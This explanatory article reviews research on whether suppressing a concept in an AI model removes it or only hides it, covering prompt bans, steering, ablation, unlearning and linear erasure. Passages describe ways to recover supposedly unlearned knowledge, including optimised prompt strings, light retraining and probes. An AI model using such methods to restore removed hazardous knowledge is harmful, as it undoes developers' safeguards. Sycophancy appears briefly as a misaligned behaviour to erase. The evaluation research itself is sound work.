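# Does suppressing a concept in an AI model remove it, or redirect the model to related concepts?

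## What would count as removing a concept

Large AI models learn a lot from their training data that their developers don't want them to repeat. A language model may reproduce private details that a person has a legal right to delete, passages from a copyrighted novel, or facts that help someone build a weapon. An image generator may imitate a living painter. Training a new model without the unwanted material is slow and expensive, so developers usually intervene in the model they already have. Suppression is anything a developer does to stop a model from expressing a concept, whether or not the concept is gone from the model. The target concept is the object, style, fact or field of knowledge that the developer wants to suppress. A neighbour is a concept or wording close to the target in meaning.

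### Where a concept sits

A neural network consists of weights, which are numbers fixed by training, and activations, which are numbers it computes afresh for each input, layer by layer. It has no separate entry for "Paris" that someone could delete. Researchers generally take a concept to be a pattern in the activations that affects the output. In *Causal Abstraction*, Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2023) describe such patterns as features that spread over many individual activations and overlap with one another. To find the pattern for Paris, a researcher changes a suspected pattern, leaves the rest alone, and checks whether the output changes as it should if the pattern stood for Paris. Because features overlap, an edit aimed at Paris can easily affect the network's representation of Lyon too.

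Suppose a developer wants a language model to forget Paris. The shallowest intervention is a prompt telling the model not to mention the city, which leaves the model itself unchanged. The developer can also change the model's activations as it runs. Steering adds a vector to the activations to strengthen or weaken a concept, and ablation deletes a direction, feature or component from them. A deeper intervention is to change the weights. Unlearning changes a trained model's weights so that it loses chosen knowledge and keeps the rest. The simplest unlearning method, gradient ascent, runs training in reverse, so that each step makes the target text less likely. Concept erasure changes a model, usually an image generator, so that it no longer produces a named concept. The deepest intervention is to filter Paris out of the training data before training starts.

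Changing a model's weights does not necessarily remove knowledge from them. In *SoK*, a survey of unlearning in language models, Ren, Xing and colleagues (2025) conclude that gradient ascent and related methods mostly control behaviour, although they were designed to remove knowledge. Some of the evidence is that, after unlearning, the model's activations for questions about the forgotten material form a separate cluster, far from those for similar questions it has never seen. A model that had lost the material should be unable to distinguish between the two kinds of question.

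### Redirection, concealment and removal

Asked for the capital of France, a model in which the concept of Paris has been suppressed might answer "Lyon", "the city with the Eiffel Tower", or a string of nonsense. All of these are examples of redirection, in which the model produces something else, often a related concept, where it used to produce the target. Redirection describes the output, and a model in either of two states can produce it. In concealment, the target no longer appears in ordinary use, but the model still holds it and someone can recover it. In removal, the model behaves like one that never learned the target, under every test applied.

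A model could answer "Lyon" in either state. A model that still links France to Paris, but has learned to swap the word at the last moment, will say Lyon. A model whose training data never mentioned Paris may also say it, since Lyon is a large French city and a reasonable guess. Yoon, Jun and No (2026) accept in *Position*, a paper about the field's terminology, that a correctly retrained model can give plausible wrong answers because it lacks the evidence for the right one.

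Whether the Eiffel Tower answer is a failure depends on what the developer wanted to remove. It often is one, because suppressing one wording can shift probability to its paraphrases. Yoon and colleagues use almost the same example, asking whether a model that must forget that Paris is the capital of France must also stop saying that the Eiffel Tower is in the capital of France. That is a policy choice that can't be made from the training data. If the developer wanted to remove only the name, the answer is compatible with success, because a model that never saw the name could still connect the tower with the capital. If the developer wanted to remove everything about the city, the answer shows that the model still has knowledge it was meant to lose.

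Nonsense is poor evidence of removal, although it looks the most thorough of the three outcomes. A model that had never been trained on text about Paris would still answer with a guess in fluent English. Gibberish on this one question suggests that the intervention targeted the question itself or damaged the model more widely.

### The retrained reference model

Telling concealment from removal therefore takes a second model. The usual standard is a retrained reference model, which a developer trains from scratch without the forget set (the examples whose influence should go) and with the retain set (the examples whose influence should stay). Write D for the full training data, F for the forget set and A for the training procedure; the reference is then A(D − F). Chance enters into training, so the formal definition compares two distributions of possible models. For every set R of models,

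Pr[unlearned model is in R] ≤ e^ε × Pr[retrained model is in R] + δ,

and the same must hold with the two models swapped. When ε and δ are close to zero, no test can do much better than a coin toss at telling which procedure produced the model.

Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, put the idea in terms of the model's weights. Suppose a developer tries to make a model unlearn that Paris is the capital of France. If unlearning has removed the answer, the resulting weights should not be predictably different from those the same process would have produced had the training data always named Lyon. Formally, the mutual information between the unlearned weights and the answer is zero. The definition only suits facts that nobody could work out from the rest of the data.

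The standard is mostly out of reach for the largest models. *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026), a survey, calls such retraining computationally infeasible for modern language models, and researchers who want a true reference tend to use small models and invented facts. Yoon and colleagues reply that the definition is still right even when retraining is infeasible, and that anyone who can't produce the reference should name the substitute. This is reasonable, but it leaves developers of large models without the reference itself. The reference also varies between training runs. In *Unlearning as Distribution Restoration*, Yang and Yeung (2026) rebuilt their references several times from the same data. At the 90th percentile, the likelihoods that two such models gave to the same fact differed by a factor of about two and a half in the typical model family, and by a factor of about eighteen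 in the noisiest. Smaller differences between an unlearned model and its reference are therefore not meaningful.

For concepts, the more awkward problem is that the reference model may still have learned the target. Suppose the forget set is a single encyclopedia article on Paris. A model retrained without it will still name the capital of France, because thousands of other documents contain that fact. *We Should Distinguish Unlearning From Untraining* (Triantafillou, Humayun and colleagues, 2026) argues that researchers have used one word for two problems. Untraining undoes the effect of a given set of examples S, and its reference is A(D − S). Unlearning, in the paper's sense, removes the whole concept behind those examples, and its reference is A(D − S_full), where S_full contains every example of the concept in the training data, including those the developer never found.

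The two goals can call for opposite actions on the same examples. If the model would have predicted the article's contents just as well without training on it, untraining requires no change, because the original model already matches its reference. Unlearning Paris from that article requires a large change, and the method has to generalise from one document to the city, as ordinary learning does from examples. Membership inference, which tries to tell whether a particular text was in the training data, is a suitable test for untraining but not for unlearning, because a model can pass it on the article and still retain its knowledge of Paris.

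Yoon and colleagues also want to split the term, but they would reserve "machine unlearning" for removing a specified dataset, which Triantafillou and colleagues call untraining. Readers therefore have to check which reference an author means. A developer who wants to remove a concept needs a reference model trained without any examples of it, but for some concepts no such model exists. Triantafillou and colleagues cite edge detection in images, an ability that may arise from so many different examples that there is no natural set to leave out. Paris is easier, though someone must still decide whether a recipe that mentions a Parisian bakery belongs in S_full.

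### Four kinds of test

The easiest test is to ask the model about France in several wordings and see whether Paris turns up. If it does, removal has failed, but if it doesn't, the concept may still be there. Kaleem (2026) showed this in *Compared to What?* with models whose contents were known. Kaleem taught two small language models the birth cities of invented people, with Paris among twelve possible cities, then kept the facts in some versions and retrained others without them. In a third group, Kaleem hid the facts by freezing the lower layers and running unlearning only on the upper ones, so the facts had to remain in the lower layers. On a scale where 0.5 means that a test cannot tell two models apart and 1 means that it separates them perfectly, the answers of this third group scored 0.52 to 0.55 against those of a model never taught the facts. Rewording the questions barely helped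 (0.51 to 0.58).

Output probabilities carry more information than the answers do. The never-taught version of the smaller model typically gave the true city a probability of about one in 8,000. The version that had undergone unlearning with negative preference optimisation (NPO), a gentler method related to gradient ascent, gave it less than one in a hundred trillion. Ignorance of a person would not explain such a low probability for their birthplace. Roughly two-thirds of the drop was general damage, since the model also gave lower probabilities to cities for people whom no version had learned about, but the rest was specific to the forgotten facts. This check requires a never-taught model for comparison.

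A tester can also search for inputs that bring the target back, either by hand or with a program that tries strings of text and keeps those that raise the probability of "Paris". But a string found by a program may itself supply the answer. In *Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive*, Feng, Xu and colleagues (2025) examined an attack that places one optimised string of 100 tokens (words or pieces of words) before every question in a multiple-choice biology test. With a vocabulary of about 32,000 tokens, the string can carry about 1,500 bits. Encoding the right answers to 55% of the test's roughly 1,300 four-way questions takes about 1,430 bits, so the string could hold those answers whatever the model knows. They then overfitted a small model to the test, optimised a string on it, and put that string before the questions given to the original model. Its accuracy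 rose from 39.9% to 53.8%.

Probing tests for a concept without relying on the model's output. A probe is a small classifier trained to read a concept from the model's internal activity, for instance to predict from the activations alone whether the answer is Paris or Cairo. *Do LLMs Really Forget?* (2026) gives a theoretical reason to look there. The final stage of a model governs what it says, while the earlier layers govern what its activity encodes, so a developer can stop a model from expressing a concept that its activity still encodes. Kaleem's hiding models fit that description, and probes at the last layer exposed them with scores of 0.81 to 0.89. *Suppression or Deletion* (2026) likewise found that most approximate unlearning methods left information recoverable in intermediate layers. A probe that finds nothing is less informative, because the weights can hold knowledge that doesn't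 show in the activity the probe reads. Deeb and Roger cite RMU, a method that pushes the activity for forget-set text towards a random direction. Probes find little in RMU models, but well-chosen prompts can still extract the knowledge.

A relearning test checks whether the weights still hold the target concept. The tester trains the suppressed model a little further and measures how fast the target returns. The tester must compare that speed with how fast a model that never knew the target learns it, since any model will say that Paris is the capital of France after enough repetitions. Only faster relearning by the suppressed model suggests that some of the concept remained.

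Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025), in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, ran that comparison under ideal conditions. They trained a model that knew English and Korean to imitate, almost perfectly, the outputs of a model trained only on English. When they then trained both on Korean, the imitator learned it much faster than the English-only model. A randomly initialized network trained to do the same imitation learned Korean about as slowly as the English-only model. All three had nearly the same outputs before the Korean training, so the difference must lie in what the first imitator's weights still held. This is a very clean demonstration that matching a reference model's outputs does not amount to removal.

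When there is no model that was never taught the facts, a tester can train the unlearned model on some of the forgotten facts and test it on others. Deeb and Roger did this with facts that can't be inferred from one another, such as the years of unrelated events. Unlearned models regained at least 88% of the accuracy that the original model reached after the same training. On invented birthdays, a model that had never learned any of them reached only 31.2%, slightly above the 25% expected from guessing among four options. The method depends on the facts being independent, which is easy to get wrong. When Feng and colleagues trained a model on questions about some invented authors, it also improved on questions about other authors who had not appeared in its training.

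The tests can also contradict each other. On a scale where 0 is a never-taught model and 1 is a model that still has the facts, Kaleem's larger NPO models scored 0.01 to 0.11 on probes and 0.70 to 0.84 on relearning. Kaleem had only one never-taught model for the relearning comparison, so the relearning range is less certain than it looks, but the smaller model showed the same split. Some authors settle such conflicts by definition. *A Lie Detector Test for Language Models* (2026) counts knowledge as concealed only if a prompt, password or trigger can recover it without any change to the weights. It therefore classifies NPO and RMU as erasure, though it acknowledges that light training can bring some of the knowledge back. The stricter definitions above count the same models as concealing the knowledge, and they are the safer choice when anyone can download and retrain a model's weights.

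Passing every test would not prove that a concept is gone. For any finite list of questions, someone could build a model that answers each one as a never-taught model would but still answers "Paris" to a question that is not on the list. Yang and Yeung built something close to this. They left a model's knowledge intact and subtracted a fixed amount from the scores of the answers it was supposed to forget. In 12 of 45 trials, the altered model passed all of their output-based checks. Their argument covers only testers who query a model from outside and have no reference to compare it with, and they expect that relearning would reveal the retained knowledge immediately. But Deeb and Roger acknowledge that relearning could also miss knowledge if a method hid each fact in a different part of the network, because training on some of the facts might then never bring back the rest.

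## Telling a language model not to mention something

Telling a model not to mention a concept can't remove the concept from the model, because a prompt doesn't change the weights. It is less obvious what the model writes instead, and whether its activations still encode the concept while the instruction is in the prompt.

An instruction not to mention something has to name or describe it, and people find such instructions hard to follow. In *Paradoxical Effects of Thought Suppression* (1987), Wegner, Schneider and colleagues asked 34 students to say their thoughts aloud for five minutes while trying not to think of a white bear, and to ring a bell whenever they failed. The bear came up more than once a minute. Students who did this task first and were then asked to think about the bear reported it about 22 times in five minutes, compared with about 16 times for students who were asked to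 think about it from the start.

### Whether the word disappears

In *The Attentional White Bear Effect in Transformer Language Models*, Ramnauth and Scassellati (2026) tested whether language models show anything similar. They worked mainly with Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model, and repeated part of the study on Mistral-7B and Gemma-7B-IT. They prepared 17 concept categories, including weapons, self-harm, fraud and religion, and 136 prompt templates that set a scene where one of the concepts might come up. They ran each template in five versions. The examples below are for the white bear, and the figures cover all the concepts.

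| Condition | Added to "Describe an arctic environment" | Outputs naming the concept | Similarity to the concept | Outputs analysed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Absent | Nothing | 10.0% | 0.275 | 408 |
| Direct mention | A request to include a white bear | 48.3% | 0.395 | 408 |
| Direct ban | "Do not mention white bear" | 0% | 0.284 | 375 |
| Indirect ban | A ban on "a large white mammal living in arctic regions" | 0% | 0.282 | 380 |
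| Unrelated ban | "Do not mention flowers" | 12.3% | 0.299 | 408 |

Ramnauth and Scassellati excluded from their suppression analyses any output that named the forbidden concept, so the zero for the direct ban doesn't show that the ban worked perfectly. The direct ban has 33 fewer outputs than the conditions without exclusions, so up to 8% of its outputs may have named the concept. With no ban, only 10% did. The instruction could have stopped the model from naming the concept altogether, or lowered the rate by about two percentage points.

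Other experiments counted the failures. Rana (2026), in *Semantic Gravity Wells*, gave the model Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct 2,500 questions with one-word answers, such as the capital of France, and told it not to use the answer. Rana first measured P₀, the probability that the model would give that answer without the ban. The chance of a violation rose with it, roughly as

p = σ(−2.95 + 2.76 × P₀),

where σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. The forbidden word appeared in 5% of answers when P₀ was below 0.2 and in 44% when it was 0.8 or higher, although individual questions varied widely around the curve. This is a harsh test, because the model had to answer in one word and couldn't use the obvious one.

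Models follow such instructions better when they have more room to rephrase. *Don't Say It!* (Candussio, Padovani and colleagues, 2026) used 194 Italian cards from Taboo, a game in which a player describes a word without saying any of the related words listed on the card. Gemma 3 4B, another small open model, followed the rules in 34% of its descriptions when the prompt didn't list the forbidden words, and in 91% when it did. With the list, OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b followed them in 72% of its descriptions, or 97% if it reasoned before answering. An instruction usually keeps a word out of the output, but it is least reliable when the model would otherwise be most likely to say that word.

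### What the model writes instead

Ramnauth and Scassellati give a hypothetical example of the drift to related concepts. A model told to describe a kitchen without mentioning knives may avoid the word but still write about cutting boards and chopping. Cutting boards belong in a description of a kitchen anyway, so they would be evidence of redirection only if the ban made the model mention them more often.

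Across all the prompts, Ramnauth and Scassellati found that outputs under the direct ban were closer in meaning to the forbidden concept than matched outputs with no ban. The average difference in similarity score was 0.012 (95% confidence interval 0.003 to 0.021), which is a small effect by the usual conventions (d = 0.23). Asking the model to include the concept raised similarity by 0.120, ten times as much. The shift toward the concept under the ban was larger for some concepts, including knives, passwords and self-harm. When told not to mention self-harm, the models often wrote about crisis management, safety planning and psychiatric care.

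The unrelated ban makes this result harder to interpret. Telling the model not to mention flowers left its outputs closer to the white bear and the other target concepts (0.299) than forbidding those concepts did (0.284). Part of that gap may arise because outputs that named the concept were counted under the unrelated ban but not under the direct one. The same imbalance raises the score of the condition with no ban, so the 0.012 difference could be an underestimate. But the unrelated ban also scored 0.024 above no ban, even though those two conditions named the concept at similar rates, so some of the drift may come from having any ban in the prompt. To separate these effects, someone would have to exclude outputs that name the concept from every condition and compare again.

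Some evidence also suggests that an instruction makes a model avoid more than the forbidden words. Candussio and colleagues asked eight people to guess the target words from the models' Taboo descriptions. They guessed 23% correctly when the model had been following an instruction, and 38% when software had blocked the forbidden words during generation. The researchers suggest that blocking makes a model paraphrase precisely, whereas an instructed model becomes overly cautious and gives little information. If so, the instruction weakens some of the associations that would help a reader guess the target. The sample is small, but the result counts against the idea that banning a concept simply redirects the model to related ones.

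### Whether the concept stays active

Ramnauth and Scassellati also trained probes to distinguish a model's activations on text about a concept from those on similar text without it. The probes detected the forbidden concept under the ban, most clearly in the early layers. At the last token, the average probe score at layer 3 was 0.39 when the prompt left the concept out and 0.67 under the direct ban, and the difference shrank in deeper layers. When activations were averaged over all tokens, the gap was largest at layer 1 (0.16 against 0.79), and the scores under the ban stayed high through nearly the whole network.

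A probe may detect the concept only because the ban puts the words "white bear" into the prompt. One set of results supports this explanation. Probes that read only the tokens associated with the concept scored 0.802 at layer 0, whether the prompt banned the concept or asked for it. Layer 0 holds the numerical codes for the words before the network has processed them, so a high score there reflects the prompt's wording rather than how the model handles the ban.

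Ramnauth and Scassellati designed the indirect ban, which describes the concept without naming it, to meet this objection. Averaged over layers, the probes scored 0.55 under the indirect ban in Llama, against 0.14 when the concept was absent. The figures were 0.46 and 0.09 for Mistral, and 0.54 and 0.13 for Gemma. A probe that merely recognised the phrase "white bear" could not produce these results, but the probes may still be responding to words in the prompt such as "white", "mammal" and "arctic". In Mistral, the effect of the indirect ban was largest at layer 0, which is consistent with this explanation.

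It is more informative to look for the concept where the text is unrelated to it. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, did this in 2025 and described the experiment in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026). Researchers told Claude models to copy out a sentence while either thinking about an unrelated word, such as "aquariums", or not thinking about it. They measured how closely the model's activations on the tokens of the copied sentence matched a vector for that word, using vectors for other unrelated words as a baseline.

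All the models represented the word more strongly when told to think about it than when told not to, but in most of them it stayed above the baseline even in the second case. In Claude Opus 4.1, the representation faded to the baseline by the final layer, so it had effectively no influence on the output. In the older Claude 3 models, it persisted through the final layer. Prompts that promised a reward or a penalty for thinking about the word gave very similar results.

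The copied sentence never mentions aquariums, so the signal measured there must have come from the instruction. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* offers a mundane explanation. Attention heads, which move information from earlier tokens to later ones, probably attend to all the earlier text to some degree, and so carry forward some information about any word in it.

Ramnauth and Scassellati found that Llama's attention to the concept's tokens was slightly lower on average under the direct ban than when the prompt asked for the concept (about 0.010 against 0.012). In some middle-layer heads, attention was higher under the ban, by 0.068 in one of them. This does not necessarily mean that the ban was failing. Rana found that Qwen attended more to the forbidden word than to "Do not" in 90% of its failures and 93% of its successes.

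A model may even need the forbidden concept in order to avoid it. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, a 2026 Anthropic paper, tested this using a technique that finds, for each word in the model's vocabulary, the direction in its activations that makes the model more likely to say that word, now or later. The researchers gave Claude sentences that implied a concept without naming it, such as one about croissants and the Louvre, and asked for a country that the sentence was not describing. When they removed the "France" direction in the earlier of the layers where this technique works, the model wrongly answered "France" about five times as often. It could still name France when asked which country the sentence described. Removing a different concept from the same category had a much smaller effect.

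If a model uses its representation of France to avoid saying "France", finding that representation with a probe doesn't mean the instruction failed. It does show that the instruction hid the concept rather than removing it. Rana's measurements also suggest this. When Qwen obeyed the ban, the probability of the forbidden word (such as "Paris"), as read from successive layers, rose until around layer 25 of 28 and only then fell.

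### Where the white bear analogy stops

The distinctive finding of Wegner and colleagues was the rebound, in which students who had first suppressed the thought later had it more often than students who had not. Ramnauth and Scassellati say that a direct equivalent in a language model would be a concept that is more active when the prompt bans it than when the prompt mentions it without a ban. Apart from some attention heads and a few early-layer readings, they found the reverse. The probe readings for the concept were strongest when the prompt asked for it, weaker under the ban, and far weaker when the prompt didn't mention it. They did not test what the model would write after the ban was lifted, which is when the students' rebound appeared.

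Their comparison was with a request to include the concept, which does more than mention it. Anthropic's 2026 experiments, which again had Claude copy an unrelated sentence, added a control prompt that only mentioned the concept. The concept almost never appeared in the activations when the prompt didn't mention it. It appeared in most trials when the prompt merely mentioned it, and at about the same rate when the prompt said "don't think about X", so forbidding the thought seems to have added little to the effect of naming it. Telling the model that the concept was irrelevant to the task brought the rate well below that of a bare mention in every model tested. These results come from tasks where the model had to hold a sum or a member of a category in mind. A third task, counting characters, gave a less regular pattern.

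Mann, Saxena and colleagues (2025), in *Don't Think of the White Bear*, claim a closer parallel with people. They told nine open models not to mention a word, followed the instruction with up to 1,024 tokens of other text, and measured the probability of the forbidden word. They report a rebound because the word was more likely soon after the instruction than at their baseline, which was the same instruction followed by the longest stretches of text. The result shows that the word became less likely as more text followed the instruction, which could equally happen if the instruction had mentioned the word without forbidding it.

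Rana's experiment is better evidence that a ban can backfire, because it compares the same question with and without one. The ban made the forbidden word more likely in 27% of failures and 13% of successes. The clearest cases were words that Qwen would probably not have said without the ban. Of about 1,000 questions with P₀ below 0.2, 62 ended in failure, and in those the ban raised the word's probability by 0.41 on average. Looking only at failures exaggerates that average, because a failure requires the word to be likely. The comparison also doesn't show whether forbidding the word caused the increase or whether naming it in any way would have done the same.

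## Steering and ablating concepts inside a running language model

Steering and ablation change a model's activations directly, whereas an instruction to avoid a concept leaves the model to work out how. The concept returns as soon as the intervention is turned off. While the intervention is on, the model may still represent the concept in a form that the intervention missed, and it has to write something else in the concept's place.

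### Three ways to suppress a direction

Most of these methods assume that a concept corresponds to a direction in the activations. At each layer, the activation for a token is a list of numbers h, often several thousand of them, which makes it a point in a space with that many dimensions. The simplest way to find a concept's direction is to compare two averages. Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025), in *AXBENCH*, a benchmark of steering methods, took 72 texts that express a concept and 72 that don't, ran a model on all of them, and subtracted one average activation from the other:

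w = mean of h with the concept − mean of h without it.

Dividing w by its length gives a direction v of length 1. The dot product h · v measures how strongly the activation h expresses the concept.

Suppose each activation had only two numbers. Activations average (5, 4) on sentences about Paris and (2, 0) on similar sentences about the rest of France. The difference is (3, 4), which has length 5, so dividing by the length gives v = (0.6, 0.8). The Paris average scores 5 × 0.6 + 4 × 0.8 = 6.2 along v, and the other average scores 1.2.

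Steering suppresses the concept by subtracting a fixed multiple of the direction:

h′ = h − αv.

If the developer chooses α = 5, the Paris average moves to (2, 0), where the other sentences were. But steering subtracts the same amount from every input, so it also moves the other sentences from (2, 0) to (−1, −4). Their score along v is now −3.8, far below either group's original score.

Projection subtracts only as much of the direction as each activation contains:

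h′ = h − (h · v)v.

For the Paris average, this gives (5, 4) − 6.2 × (0.6, 0.8) = (1.28, −0.96). The other average moves to the same point, and both now have a component of zero along v.

The third method uses a sparse autoencoder, a second network that researchers train to rewrite each activation as a sum of a few features from a large dictionary. (Researchers also train them on image generators.) The sum has the form

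h ≈ b + a₁d₁ + a₂d₂ + …,

where b is a constant, each d is a feature's fixed direction, and each a measures how active that feature is. Most of the a values are zero for any given token. To switch a feature off, a researcher sets its a to zero and passes the remaining sum on to the rest of the model. In the two-number example, the dictionary might contain a Paris feature with direction (0.6, 0.8) and a France feature with direction (1, 0). The Paris average is then five units of Paris plus two units of France, and switching off the Paris feature leaves (2, 0).

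| Average activation | Original | Steering, α = 5 | Projection | Paris feature off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentences about Paris | (5, 4) | (2, 0) | (1.28, −0.96) | (2, 0) |
| Other sentences about France | (2, 0) | (−1, −4) | (1.28, −0.96) | (2, 0) |

The France feature points partly in the same direction as Paris, so projection also shrinks France's contribution from length 2 to 1.6. Switching off the Paris feature leaves France intact, but the result still has a component of 1.2 along v. The example also assumes a perfect dictionary. A real sparse autoencoder only approximates the activation, and its features don't always match the concepts people have in mind.

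Wu and colleagues tested how well such methods make a model write about a concept, not how well they stop it from doing so. They scored each response for the concept, relevance to the request and fluency. A plain prompt beat every method that acts on activations, and sparse autoencoder features did worse than the difference between averages. Suppression may behave differently, but the result is a reason not to assume that acting on activations gives a developer finer control than prompting does.

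### What projection leaves behind

Projection makes the averages of the two groups equal, but the groups can still differ in other ways. In the two-number example, every projected activation lies on one line, so a single number gives its position. Both groups average 1.6, but three Paris sentences might lie at 1.1, 1.1 and 2.6, while three other sentences all lie at 1.6. Checking whether the position differs from 1.6 would then identify the Paris sentences perfectly.

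Researchers ran into a related problem with word vectors, an older technique that represents each word as a fixed list of numbers, with similar lists for words used in similar contexts. These vectors linked many occupations to one gender. One remedy projected out a gender direction computed from ten pairs of words such as "he" and "she". Gonen and Goldberg (2019), in *Lipstick on a Pig*, tested the result on the 500 words with the strongest male bias in the original vectors and the 500 with the strongest female bias, excluding words like "mother" that are gendered by definition. A standard algorithm sorted the projected vectors into two clusters that matched the original bias for 92.5% of the words, compared with 99.9% before projection. A nonlinear classifier trained on 1,000 biased words predicted the bias of 4,000 others with 88.9% accuracy, down from 98.3% before projection.

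Gonen and Goldberg explain that projection barely changes the similarities between most words. "Nurse" is no longer closer to "she" than to "he", but it is still close to "receptionist", "caregiver" and "teacher". Anyone who knows the bias of those neighbours can work out the bias of "nurse".

The choice of direction was part of the problem. The clustering algorithm divides two clusters with a flat boundary, as a linear classifier does, so a linear classifier could have recovered most of the bias. The direction the developers removed therefore can't have captured the whole average difference between stereotypically male and female words.

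Linear concept erasure fixes this by working from labelled examples of the concept itself. *LEACE* (Belrose et al., 2023) introduced the best-known method and proved that no linear classifier can do better than a constant guess if, and only if, the examples under each label have the same average activation. Equal averages are sufficient because a linear classifier's average output for a group equals its output at the group's average activation. For any convex loss, which includes the usual losses for training classifiers, the average loss over a group is at least the loss at that average output. So if all the groups share one average, no linear classifier can have a lower loss than the best constant guess.

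Simple projection along the difference between the averages already meets this condition. LEACE meets it with the smallest possible change to the activations, measured by mean squared distance. It is a closed-form method, which means that a formula gives the answer without any training. For a concept that is either present or absent, the formula reduces to

h′ = h − δ × [δᵀΣ⁻¹(h − μ)] / [δᵀΣ⁻¹δ],

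where δ is the difference between the two averages, μ is the overall average, and Σ is the covariance matrix, which records how the numbers in the activation vary together. In the two-number example, with equally many sentences of each kind, μ is (3.5, 2), and LEACE moves both averages there. The Paris sentences lose half the difference and the other sentences gain half. Erasure in this sense doesn't make a text about Paris look like a text without Paris. It gives every text the same average amount of Paris.

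Belrose and colleagues tested the method on short biographies labelled with the person's gender and profession, using activations from BERT, an older language model. After they erased gender information from the activations, linear classifiers trained on them could no longer predict gender better than chance, while accuracy at predicting profession fell only from 79.3% to 77.3%. The profession classifier had also recognised some professions better in one gender than in the other. A measure of that gap fell from 0.198 to 0.084 after erasure, but rose to 0.158 when the researchers retrained the profession classifier on the edited activations.

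The rebound is compatible with the proof, because equal averages over all biographies don't imply equal averages among nurses or among surgeons. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) distinguishes LEACE's overall guarantee from the stricter condition that the averages match within each category of a task. It also points out that some linear scores can still be useful for ranking when the averages are equal. In the six sentences above, for example, two of the three Paris sentences lie below all the others, so a cut-off at 1.35 classifies five of the six correctly, even though no linear classifier can beat a constant guess on a convex loss.

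The guarantee also doesn't cover nonlinear classifiers, such as neural networks. Avitan, Goldberg and Elazar (2026), in *MANCE*, applied LEACE to middle-layer activations from 13 language models to erase three concepts: a person's gender, whether a response was safe, and sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear. They then trained small neural networks to find the concepts in what was left. On average, these networks were about 19 percentage points more accurate than always guessing the more common answer. The leftover information was mainly about gender and safety, because linear erasure was enough for sycophancy.

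MANCE removes most of what LEACE misses. It trains a nonlinear probe and finds, for each activation, the direction u in which the probe's output changes fastest. It then restricts u to directions in which the activations of natural text also vary nearby, and applies

h′ = h − λ(h · u)u.

With λ = 1, this is the projection formula, except that u differs between activations. MANCE repeats the step many times and trains a new probe every eight rounds, because each edit can expose information the previous probe had not used.

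Adding MANCE to LEACE cut what was left of the targeted concept from 19 points to 1.5, and lowered accuracy by no more than one point on a second concept that the researchers wanted to keep, such as profession. When they allowed a loss of up to three points, a version that also equalized the spread of the two groups brought the average leftover to almost zero, in 37 of the 39 combinations of model and concept. A version without the restriction to natural variation left 6 to 10 points.

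This is strong evidence that linear erasure leaves real information behind, and that a developer can remove much more of it without badly damaging the rest. Avitan and colleagues caution that they measured recovery with only one kind of probe, and that another kind might succeed. They also measured only what probes could detect, so the experiment doesn't show what a model would write with its activations altered this way.

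Belrose and colleagues ran models with part of speech, such as noun or verb, erased at every layer. The prediction error of LLaMA 7B, an open model from Meta, rose from 0.69 to 1.73 bits per byte of text, while erasing random directions left it at 0.69, so the model clearly relied on the erased information. But grammar is so basic to language that this result is a poor guide to how a model would write without the concept of Paris. Belrose and colleagues called for tests on much narrower concepts.

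### What a model answers without the concept

In *Sparse Feature Coactivation Reveals Causal Semantic Modules in Large Language Models*, Deng, Hu and colleagues (2025) tested narrower concepts and recorded the answers. They used Gemma 2 2B, a small open model, with a sparse autoencoder of 16,384 features at each layer. They linked features in neighbouring layers that became active on the same tokens of a prompt, discarded features that respond to more than 1% of ordinary text, and treated each connected group as a candidate concept. They then switched off a whole group and compared the model's most likely next tokens before and after.

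| Question | Group switched off | Top answer before | Top answers after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capital of China | China | Beijing 97% | Madrid 39%, Warsaw 10%, Rome 9.5% |
| Capital of Nigeria | Nigeria | Abuja 85% | "New" 7.7%, Islamabad 7.3%, Kathmandu 6.0% |
| Currency of China | China | Yuan 80% | Euro 64%, Lira 20%, Krone 3.1% |
| Capital of China | Capital city | Beijing 97% | "the" 12%, China 6.7%, Beijing 6.4% |
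| Spanish for "love" | Love | Amor 41% | A quotation mark 5.9%, El 4.9%, La 4.4% |
| Spanish for "love" | Spanish | Amor 41% | Love 42%, love 14% |
| First letter of "break" | First letter | B 62% | K 30%, E 14%, k 13% |

With the concept of China switched off, the model still produced a capital city, and when asked about money it still produced a currency. Each question supplies a country and a type of fact, and the model kept using the one that remained. When the researchers switched off "capital city" instead, the likely answers included China, Beijing and Shanghai.

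Suppression redirected the model to related answers, but not to the most closely related ones. Tokyo would be a closer substitute for Beijing than Madrid is. For Nigeria, the five most likely tokens pointed to cities in Asia rather than to other African capitals. The model seems to have kept the category and chosen another likely answer within it. In the translation of "love", the remaining category was very wide. The model had lost the word but kept the language, and no Spanish word had a probability above 5%.

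Deng and colleagues chose the group to represent each country partly by looking at these outputs, and preferred groups whose removal changed one part of the answer while leaving the other intact. The country results therefore show that such groups exist, but do not show that ablating a concept usually has this effect. The prompts also began with three examples of countries and their capitals, which would encourage any model to name a capital. General damage to the model is a less likely explanation, because its accuracy on questions about the other countries and facts stayed at about 100%.

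The first-letter result looks like the most precise redirection. With "first letter" switched off, the model's five most likely answers for "break" were K, E and A in upper or lower case, all letters from later in the word. Deng and colleagues suggest that the group encodes first position, so without it the model can still pick out a letter but lacks the information about which one to pick. The result for "like" was more mixed: the most likely answer was A (13%), which isn't in the word, followed by I (6.8%), which is. Ablating groups from these verb tasks also cut the model's accuracy on unrelated questions about countries to 73%. The "break" example therefore suggests redirection, but some of the change may come from wider damage.

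The researchers also switched off one concept while strengthening another, which gave a clearer sign that related knowledge survives. Switching off China and strengthening Nigeria made the model answer questions about China as if they were about Nigeria, and such swaps worked 96% of the time across all the countries. When the researchers tried to replace "fish" with another word in the translation task, the model often produced words for the sea, a river or a boat. For example, replacing "fish" with "here" in Spanish and German produced the word for "sea". Deng and colleagues suggest that other knowledge about water stayed active after the fish features were switched off, and combined with the new word. They describe this as anecdotal, but it is the most direct example in their study of related concepts replacing a suppressed one.

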